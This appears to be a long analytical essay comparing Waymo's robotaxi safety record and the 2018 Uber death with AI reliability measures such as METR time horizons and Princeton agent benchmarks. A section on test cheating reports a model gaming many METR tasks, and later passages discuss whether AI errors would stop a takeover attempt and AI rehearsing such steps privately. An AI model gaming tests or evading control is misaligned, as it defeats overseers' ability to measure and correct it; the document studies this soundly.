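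Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times during the quarter, about 4 times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Waymo says the staff give the car extra information in unusual situations and the car still does the driving. These stops are not near-crashes, and a car that can detect when it doesn't have a reliable reading of a situation is much safer than one that can't. But Waymo must keep paying people to help, and the amount of help grows with the miles driven, including miles without passengers.

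Reports disagree slightly about how many cities Waymo serves. *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt, 2026) and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) both give 14 from the start of September, while some other reports give 13. Fourteen fits the earlier record, since ChinaTechNews counted 11 in August and Denver, San Diego and Tampa then opened. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five existing areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

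Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began removing these employees from some cars in January 2026. In China, Baidu reported a peak of about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets.

### How safe the cars are

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone, or about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

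Waymo counts every such crash in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police records for the same counties, excluding freeways, and Waymo's researchers give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. They also raise the human injury figure, because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction 74%, so the conclusion would change little.

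The size of the reduction depends heavily on each city's human crash rate. Waymo's injury-crash rate was only slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, at 0.67 against 0.56, but the human rate was more than three times as high in San Francisco. The reduction was therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. Waymo also had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, presumably because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

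The average human driver is a fairly low bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. An insurance study addressed part of this objection by comparing Waymo with recent car models. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo took part in that study too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. This method can't show how often the cars crash, but its results for intersections also favor automated driving.

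Empty cars might also make the injury figures look better, because there is nobody inside to hurt. But the airbag figures show almost the same reduction, and Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

The comparison does not cover freeways or snow, and it can't adjust for the time of day. It measures the cars together with their remote staff, on streets that Waymo has chosen and mapped. It also combines many versions of the software, so a dangerous new version might go unnoticed for some time.

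Deaths in crashes involving autonomous cars are still too rare to show whether the cars are safer than human drivers in this respect. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a 2022 American rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 224 million miles without a death to show that autonomous cars are at least as safe. Waymo has driven further than that, but the calculation doesn't apply because people have died in crashes involving its cars, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

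California counts even the slightest contact as a collision, so its collision figures look much worse than the injury figures. Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of data the state has published. In Los Angeles County, Waymo's crashes rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). Waymo's cars were standing still in 82 of their 186 crashes in the county in 2026 up to early October.

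### The 2026 freeway pause

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, reports that on 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them.

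On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. SFist (2026) quotes one passenger who said the car went through cones, swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police.

Waymo said its cars safely pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate they would have passed about 380,000 between 11 April and 18 May, so the 13 failures in the filing would be one in 29,000 passes. But most of those zones were probably on ordinary streets, so the failure rate on freeways was presumably much higher. The failures also came in clusters, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same roadworks.

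Waymo suspended freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, the four areas that had them (Miami Herald, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*). It recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software between 16 and 29 June. The new version recognises freeway construction zones better and slows down when it suspects one. Waymo says it first returned to freeways on 25 June, but public rides resumed only on 29 July, in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). Hubbard thinks the pause may explain why California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August before the September record.

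## What autonomous driving suggests about AI in general

Driverless cars took about a decade to get from a near-perfect ride to a growing business, and people often cite that decade when they argue about how long AI might stay unreliable. It wasn't an unreliable phase in the full sense, because a car that drives almost perfectly still needs a driver, so the cars saved hardly any labour until their errors became very rare. Driving is therefore better evidence of how long it takes to remove the last errors than of how useful a flawed system can be in the meantime.

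### A lost bet

In early 2016, Paul Christiano bet at even odds that people in ten American cities would be able to hail self-driving cars by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets and lost them. In April 2016, he put the chance at 60%. Looking back in July 2023, he thought 30% to 40% would have been reasonable and 10% would have been about as bad a forecast as 60%.

A missed forecast like this should change people's minds only a little. Suppose an optimist had given the predicted event a 60% chance and a sceptic had given it 30%. The optimist therefore gave a 40% chance to it not happening, and the sceptic gave 70%. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the sceptic by 70 to 40, or about 64% to 36%.

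When a reader then asked Christiano for a new forecast, his median was two and a half years for ten of the 50 largest cities, which points to January 2026. Waymo opened in its tenth metropolitan area on 24 February 2026, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). The strict condition was probably met some months later, because riders in the four newest areas needed invitations at first and a metropolitan area isn't quite the same as a large city. The original bet was therefore about three years too early on a wait of about ten years.

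Christiano also gave a 30% chance that transformative AI, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert, would arrive by July 2033. He had spent 10 to 20 hours studying self-driving cars and thousands of hours on AI. People who worked on the cars had thought his 30% for self-driving was too high, whereas the AI researchers he most respected thought his 30% for transformative AI was too low.

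The growth of robotaxis makes the lost bet weaker evidence that AI will take many decades, but it doesn't show whether this second 30% forecast is right. The forecast is about systems that could stand in for any expert, which would probably mark the end of an unreliable phase, so it doesn't cover when such a phase might begin.

### Average performance and worst cases

In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Alyssa Vance, who had worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, explained the delay. Benchmarks usually measure average performance, but a self-driving car has to match people's performance in the worst cases. Americans drive about 100 million miles per traffic death. If drivers make 100 decisions a mile, that is about one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions. Redwood Research had been working on worst-case performance, and its text models still failed about 3 times in 100,000.

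Readers objected that drivers can correct most bad decisions with the next one, and that engineers have spent a century making roads and cars more forgiving. If only one decision every ten miles could kill someone, the fatal error rate would be one in 10 million. That is a thousand times worse than Vance's figure but still 300 times better than Redwood's models, so the argument still holds.

Waymo's safety record suggests that machines can meet this standard, at least for injuries. Waymo achieved that record by combining neural networks with several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, remote staff and the option of stopping, not with a network that is right 9,999,999,999 times out of 10 billion. Human reliability depends on similar help. One of Vance's readers recalled that pilots make an error every six minutes or so, but have time to notice and correct it.

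Developers could surround other AI systems with safeguards too, which might be quicker than making the models themselves more reliable. But safeguards often make a system less useful. At McDonald's, for example, the language model wasn't allowed to write anything customers would hear, and people approved every line in advance.

### The march of nines

Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that making cars reliable was a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had got through two or three in his five years there, or about one every two years. Ord's assumption that AI agents fail at a constant rate implied a similar pace for them when their time horizons were doubling every seven months. The similarity may be a coincidence, because Karpathy was guessing and Ord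 has since given up that assumption.

Karpathy also said self-driving was far from finished, because he would count it as finished only when people no longer needed driving licences. Waymo's fleet has roughly doubled since he said this, but self-driving is still far from that standard.

However, steady work on reducing errors need not lead to steady growth in use. A self-driving taxi saves no wages while an employee still has to sit at the wheel. Once errors are rare enough for the car to run without the employee, the company can expand quickly. In February 2026, Waymo opened in four cities on the same day. Other jobs could follow this pattern wherever employers wait for AI to reach a certain level of reliability. People who tracked only the number of users would then have little warning of a sudden increase.

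Patel suggested that engineers had spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense, which today's large models already have. Moving AI into a new job might then be like moving a robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was only partly convinced, because he thought the models still had many gaps. Waymo's expansion shows that launching in later cities can be much quicker than in the first, but the cars do the same job in every city, while an AI that moves from accounting to chemistry has to do a different one.

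### The speed limit

Narayanan's proposed speed limit on AI progress fits driving well. He told Cotra that systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations doing real tasks. Waymo had been carrying the public on freeways for about five months when its cars began driving into closed construction zones. In December 2025, after Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles, many of its cars froze at San Francisco junctions when a power cut put out the traffic lights.

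The limit on testing also loosened as the cars improved. Waymo's fleet now drives a million miles in less than two days. Once a product is good enough to sell, its revenue pays for further testing. Software can spread much faster than cars because nobody has to build a vehicle for each new copy, and Karpathy granted that digital work is far easier than anything physical.

Narayanan said it would count against the speed limit if skills that AI learns in games carried over to open-ended tasks, or if developers built truly convincing simulations. Robotaxis can't settle the question because Waymo relied on both simulation and real roads, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed.

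### A death during the slow years

A long unreliable period gives people time to find a system's faults, but they may also stop looking for them. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

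The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The software's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also limited emergency braking to avoid false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

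She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. About five months before the crash, Uber had started sending out one operator per car instead of two. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the braking kept the car from hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed of impact to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

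The NTSB cites extensive research showing that people are very poor at watching for a machine's failures, and that they get worse as the failures get rarer. It nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, calls this finding inexplicable, because he argues that so many routine trips had made a loss of vigilance inevitable. The cited research supports much of his objection, but the operator was streaming a television show, which is more than a loss of vigilance.

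Making a machine more reliable could do little for safety if the person watching it becomes less attentive. Suppose a machine makes a serious error once in 100 tasks and the watcher catches 90% of these errors, so one task in 1,000 goes wrong. The developer then makes the machine ten times more reliable, so it errs once in 1,000 tasks, but the watcher gets bored and catches only 20% of the errors. Now one task in 1,250 goes wrong, a reduction of only a fifth.

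People who review AI-written research are in a similar position to the operator. After a few months of sound reports, they will probably read the next one less carefully. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two operators and installed cameras that send an alert when an operator looks away for several seconds. A laboratory could use two independent reviewers and plant occasional errors to check whether the reviewers are still paying attention.

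Waymo depends much less on constant human monitoring because its cars send remote staff a request for help when the software is uncertain, a warning that Uber's software did not give.

### What else people did with the time

Companies delayed partly because the cars weren't safe enough, but the delay also gave engineers time to remove faults and researchers time to work out what "safe enough" might mean. Waymo (2022) modeled an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger, a stricter standard than the average human driver, and reported that its system avoided more collisions than the model did. A company launching in 2017 would not have had this test.

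International rules took longer, roughly ten years according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. They must also have an audited system for managing safety and report on how their vehicles perform after launch. The rules rely on these duties more than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. This is probably sensible for a system whose worst failures nobody has thought of yet, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever assesses the safety case.

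The United States made less progress. After Herzberg's death, the NTSB complained of a "lack of federal safety standards" (Insurance Journal, 2019). It asked the federal road safety regulator to require developers to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. In July 2026 the government was still working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

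Some faults also lasted for years after they were widely known. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article by former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings, describes robotaxis driving through active fire scenes and over fallen power lines. In one case, a firefighter had to break a window to get the car out of the way. Three years later, the Department of Transportation was still urging developers to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). A congressman introduced a bill on the problem that month (Maxwell 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*).

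A passenger who has a smooth ride may never learn that another Waymo blocked a fire engine, which fits the view that companies first fix the faults their customers notice. The history of autonomous driving should also worry safety researchers who hope that a long unreliable period would give society time to set rules before powerful AI arrives. Autonomous driving had a long delay, a widely reported death and a clear official recommendation, yet the cars still arrived before the federal rules.

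### Comparing driving with other AI work

How far these lessons apply depends on the kind of work. Software and conceptual safety research differ from driving and from each other.

| | Robotaxis | AI agents writing software | AI doing conceptual safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Possibly a death | Small in a prototype, large in a bank's systems | Small until someone relies on it, then possibly catastrophic |
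| Can people check the work before using it? | No | Often, with tests | Only by judgement |
| Can a company use it privately? | Hardly, because roads are public | Yes | Yes |
| Can it speed up its own development? | Only through data and revenue | Yes, directly | Probably not much |
| Does a regulator control entry? | Yes, in places such as California | Rarely | No |
| Are failures visible and limited? | Mostly | Often visible, not always limited | Possibly neither |

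Karpathy and Christiano disagree about how much harm software errors can do. Karpathy thinks serious software resembles driving, since one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel added that a mistake as rare as a human driver's crash, which he put at one every seven years, would turn up much sooner in an agent's code because agents write so fast. Christiano saw no basis for expecting reliability to hold back software engineering as much as it held back driving, because engineers can write tests and think before they commit to anything. Karpathy's view probably fits software such as payment systems, and Christiano's probably fits prototypes, which people can throw away if they are bad.

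Whether people can check an AI's work before it takes effect seems to matter more than how serious an error would be. A car has to act within a fraction of a second, so nobody can review its decisions first, and it can use only a computer that the vehicle can carry and power. One reader of Christiano's account of the bets calculated that Tesla's driving computer used about 0.7% of the battery over a ten-hour drive, and that a hundred times as much computing would use about 65%. An AI that writes code overnight in a data centre doesn't have these limits, so its developer can pay for more computing and more checking wherever a good checker exists.

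Errors are harder to detect in conceptual safety research than in driving, where a crash is obvious. Waymo could count the injuries in its crashes and compare them with human drivers', but there is no comparable count of subtly wrong arguments about how a superintelligence would behave. The history of autonomous driving may therefore make errors in conceptual research look easier to remove than they are.

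Cotra worries most about AI companies using their models privately. Uber had to test on public roads, so its worst failure became a police matter within minutes, whereas an AI company can use a new model internally for months. Cotra told Narayanan that companies might apply AI almost exclusively to building better AI, so the rest of the world would feel few effects until late. Narayanan expects gradual change whatever happens inside the companies. But he said he would change his views substantially if internal records showed staff handing over broad responsibilities to AI, such as leading teams and moving large sums of money.

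The same private use could let AI speed up its own development. A robotaxi collects useful data, but it can't write the next version of its software. Suppose three more nines of reliability are needed and the first takes two years. At that pace, all three would take six years. If AI doubles the speed of the work after each nine, they would take two years, one year and six months, or three and a half years in all.

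Karpathy doubts that anything so dramatic will happen. Engineers have always used software to build better software, and he expects economic growth to stay at about 2% a year. Patel replied that earlier tools helped workers, whereas advanced AI would be more like billions of additional workers. Evidence from driving can't settle their disagreement, because a self-driving car replaces only drivers.

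Regulators can keep a robotaxi off the road, but companies rarely need approval before letting an AI agent write code. Some professions with strict rules, such as medicine, may adopt AI slowly. Cotra's reply is that cautious adopters affect only how long AI takes to reach every job, not when the first dangerous use occurs, because criminals don't seek approval.

Finally, a crash usually harms a few people, and a car that can't handle a situation can generally stop. Stopping can also cause problems, and Cummings describes a traffic jam of 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their control centre. Still, society survived every failure and engineers could learn from it. Vance accepted that commercial pressure would push companies to reduce rare errors, but feared it might produce AI that is almost always safe and then fails catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. People might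 not get a second try after such a failure.

Work most resembles driving when AI has to act quickly in the world and its mistakes are hard to undo. Surgery, running a power grid and spending a customer's money all fit this description, and AI will probably take on such jobs late. Mathematics, drafting and most programming don't fit it, so AI could transform them while still making many mistakes. AI would then have the mix of usefulness and unreliability that an unreliable phase requires, as long as a takeover attempt is more like driving than like mathematics. A takeover attempt is only partly like driving, because an AI could rehearse the technical steps in private.

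Autonomous driving shows that a decade can separate an impressive demonstration from a working product, even with billions of dollars behind it, and that the gap can then close quickly. But it is only one case, so it can't show how common this pattern is. It probably gets so much attention because the wait was so long. In the interview where he described the march of nines, Karpathy also mentioned coding agents such as Claude Code, which he was already using though they had barely existed a year earlier.

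## Measurements of how reliable AI systems are now

Mathematics already looks like a field in an unreliable phase, because AI has made progress on hundreds of open problems in 2026 even though most of its attempts fail. It is less clear whether the rest of the economy has entered one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that AI keeps overtaking people on new benchmarks while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly. That impact is well short of the industrial revolution's, which is Karnofsky's standard for transformative AI. If the unreliable phase has begun, it has probably begun in only a few fields.

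Measurements can also show how quickly errors are becoming less common. They are weaker evidence of whether the remaining errors would stop an AI from taking control, since most tests cover programming and office work.

### Twelve measures on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton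 team used the remaining 26.

Every agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed data formats, and asked the agents to rate their own confidence when they finished. This produced 12 measures:

- for consistency, whether repeated runs give the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same
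- for robustness, how much the success rate falls when tools fail, when formats change and when someone rewords the instructions
- for predictability, whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate on average (calibration), whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails (discrimination), and a score that combines the two
- for safety, how often an agent breaks a rule, such as the rule to check a customer's identity, and how much harm the violations do

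Outcome consistency measures how alike the results of repeated runs are. It is the average across tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is again the share of a task's runs that succeed. If an agent succeeds on all five runs of one task, four of another and three of a third, the tasks score 1, 0.36 and 0.04. The agent's consistency is then about 0.47, even though 80% of its runs succeeded. With only five runs per task, luck can raise the score somewhat. An agent with an even chance of success on every run should score 0, but would score 0.2 on average.

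Overall reliability rose slightly over two years in which the models became much more accurate. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended tasks leave more ways to go wrong. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. The agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when a request was reworded, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem.

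The newest models broke fewer rules in τ-bench than earlier ones, and their confidence was closer to their real success rates. But good calibration alone doesn't save reviewers any work. An agent that fails 20 tasks out of 100 is perfectly calibrated if it reports 80% confidence on every task, and someone still has to check all 100 to find the failures. If it instead reported low confidence on 30 tasks that included all the failures, the reviewer would only need to check those 30. The ability to separate likely failures from likely successes, called discrimination, mostly improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the latest models.

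The independent firm Artificial Analysis runs a narrower test on more recent models, asking them factual questions and measuring how often they guess when they don't know the answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

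These differences greatly affect how often users get wrong answers. If two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, the one that guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of its answers are wrong. The one that guesses on 4% of the rest gives one or two wrong answers, or under 3%. Gemini 4 Carbon led the firm's overall ranking when these results came out, so a model can be very capable without guessing much. But the test covers only facts, and admitting ignorance of a fact is easier than noticing a flaw in one's own research plan.

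The consistency formula partly supports the view that reliability is just part of skill. An agent that succeeds on 99% of its runs can't have an outcome consistency below 0.96, no matter how its failures are spread across tasks. Agents are inconsistent mostly on tasks near the limit of what they can do. Inconsistency may persist in practice because people give better agents harder tasks.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

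METR's time horizons show much faster progress. To calculate them, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results and uses it to estimate both the 50% and the 80% horizon.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column of the table is the ratio of the two horizons.

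| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

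The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons shows no sign of shrinking, since METR's original 2025 study found a ratio of four to six. But both horizons have been doubling about every 129 days. At that pace, even if the ratio is six, a new agent about 11 months from now should complete 80% of the time a task that an agent completes half the time today. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and eight months later the early Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon longer than that.

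This is compatible with the Princeton results because the two groups measure different things. METR's 80% horizon rises if an agent gets better at long tasks. Rabanser and colleagues would count most of that improvement as accuracy, and would separately measure how much the agent's results still vary from run to run.

The 80% horizon also measures a mix of reliability and ability. An agent's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon partly because there are tasks it can't do at all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

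The exact time horizons are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the early Mythos Preview's 50% success horizon is 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

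Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but steadily do after that. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

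### Cheating on the tests

In June, METR (2026) could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on so many tasks. The 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, as it normally does, 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not regard any of these figures as robust.

The 11-hour figure is most relevant to an employer who wants the job done honestly, but it may be too reassuring for someone worried about control. A model that finds a loophole in a long, difficult test has failed to do what its developers intended, but it has not shown a lack of skill. Such failures would do little to prevent a takeover, and a table of success rates does not separate them from ordinary mistakes.

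Undetected cheating also makes AI look better than it is. According to Metavert, METR reviewed the successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

### Success on paid work

Office work differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and come with instructions clear enough for a newcomer to do them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks from its own staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

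By METR's curve, the early Mythos Preview should finish roughly 80% of three-hour tasks, so 46% from OpenAI's agents half a year later looks low. The models are different, but OpenAI reported that its agents do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports disagreement about what that gap means. The agents may lack judgement, or they may just lack the background knowledge that an employee picks up in the first few months. Better access to documents and past discussions could quickly supply that knowledge. If staff now give the agents harder tasks than they did in March, the agents have improved more than the rise to 46% suggests.

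Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. So code isn't always easy for AI, even though people can run it to see whether it works. This code presumably has to be very fast and fit into a large existing system, and a quick test may not show whether it does.

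The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent passes a project if people judge its work to be at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

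A system that fails on most projects can still save money. Suppose a client tries AI first, can tell whether the result is good, and hires a freelancer if it isn't. If AI succeeds with probability *p*, this saves money on average when the attempt and the check together cost less than *p* times the freelancer's fee. For a $1,000 project, that limit was $25 in October 2025 and $413 a year later. Checking a logo or a video takes minutes, so trying AI first probably now makes sense for many such projects, even with a 59% failure rate. It might not make sense for a set of accounts, because the check alone could cost $413.

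AI systems are also helping to develop their successors despite making errors. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right, these systems are shortening the unreliable phase.

### A low hit rate in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

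Whether a success rate is high enough depends on how much harm a failure does. An airline would never use a customer service agent that handled 9% of calls properly. If a success is worth 1 and a failure does harm *L* after whatever checking people do, an attempt that takes almost no resources is worth making when the success rate *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). The system has to succeed more than 50% of the time if a failure does as much harm as a success does good, 91% if it does ten times as much, and 99.9% if it does a thousand times as much. When people can spot and discard every failure, *L* is close to zero and almost any success rate is high enough. Retries then raise the success rate, as long as the attempts are independent.

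A proof also has to be found only once, and then everyone can use it, whereas a call centre has to get each new call right. For discoveries in general, raising the success rate from 0% to 9% may therefore matter far more than raising it from 90% to 99%.

Even in mathematics, people still have to do much of the checking. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. That leaves about 400 papers for people to read. If each takes an expert a week, one mathematician would need about eight years to read them all. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

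### Work that is hard to check

METR has started to include tasks without an automatic score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, covers work relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

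Both tasks resemble safety research more than most benchmarks do. Finding out whether a model is hiding its aims requires designing a test that would reveal them, and much of the conceptual work consists of judging arguments. The results on these two tasks so far support the prediction that AI will produce slop where nobody can easily check its work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own everyday work and grades the results by hand. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models did 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. Less than a month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported averages of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither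 model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, nor did the other four.

A model can easily get a high average mark and still produce no acceptable work. If a report has to meet ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 14% of the time, assuming the chances are independent. Otherwise, an employee has to find and fix the missing parts. How much time the model saves depends on how long this takes compared with writing the report from scratch.

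The weaknesses Hong describes in the research tasks are mostly in judgement. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a particular problem for using AI to check AI, since a model that can't recognise better work will miss what needs correcting. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores but are 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, so a benchmark score is a poor guide to how useful a model will be for this kind of task.

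METR has noticed similar problems when testing models before release. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

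Wentworth's explanation, that training rewards correct answers only where people can check them, probably accounts for part of the difference. Poor access to background knowledge may also contribute, as with OpenAI's research tasks. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving agents everything an experienced employee knows and measuring how much of the difference remains.

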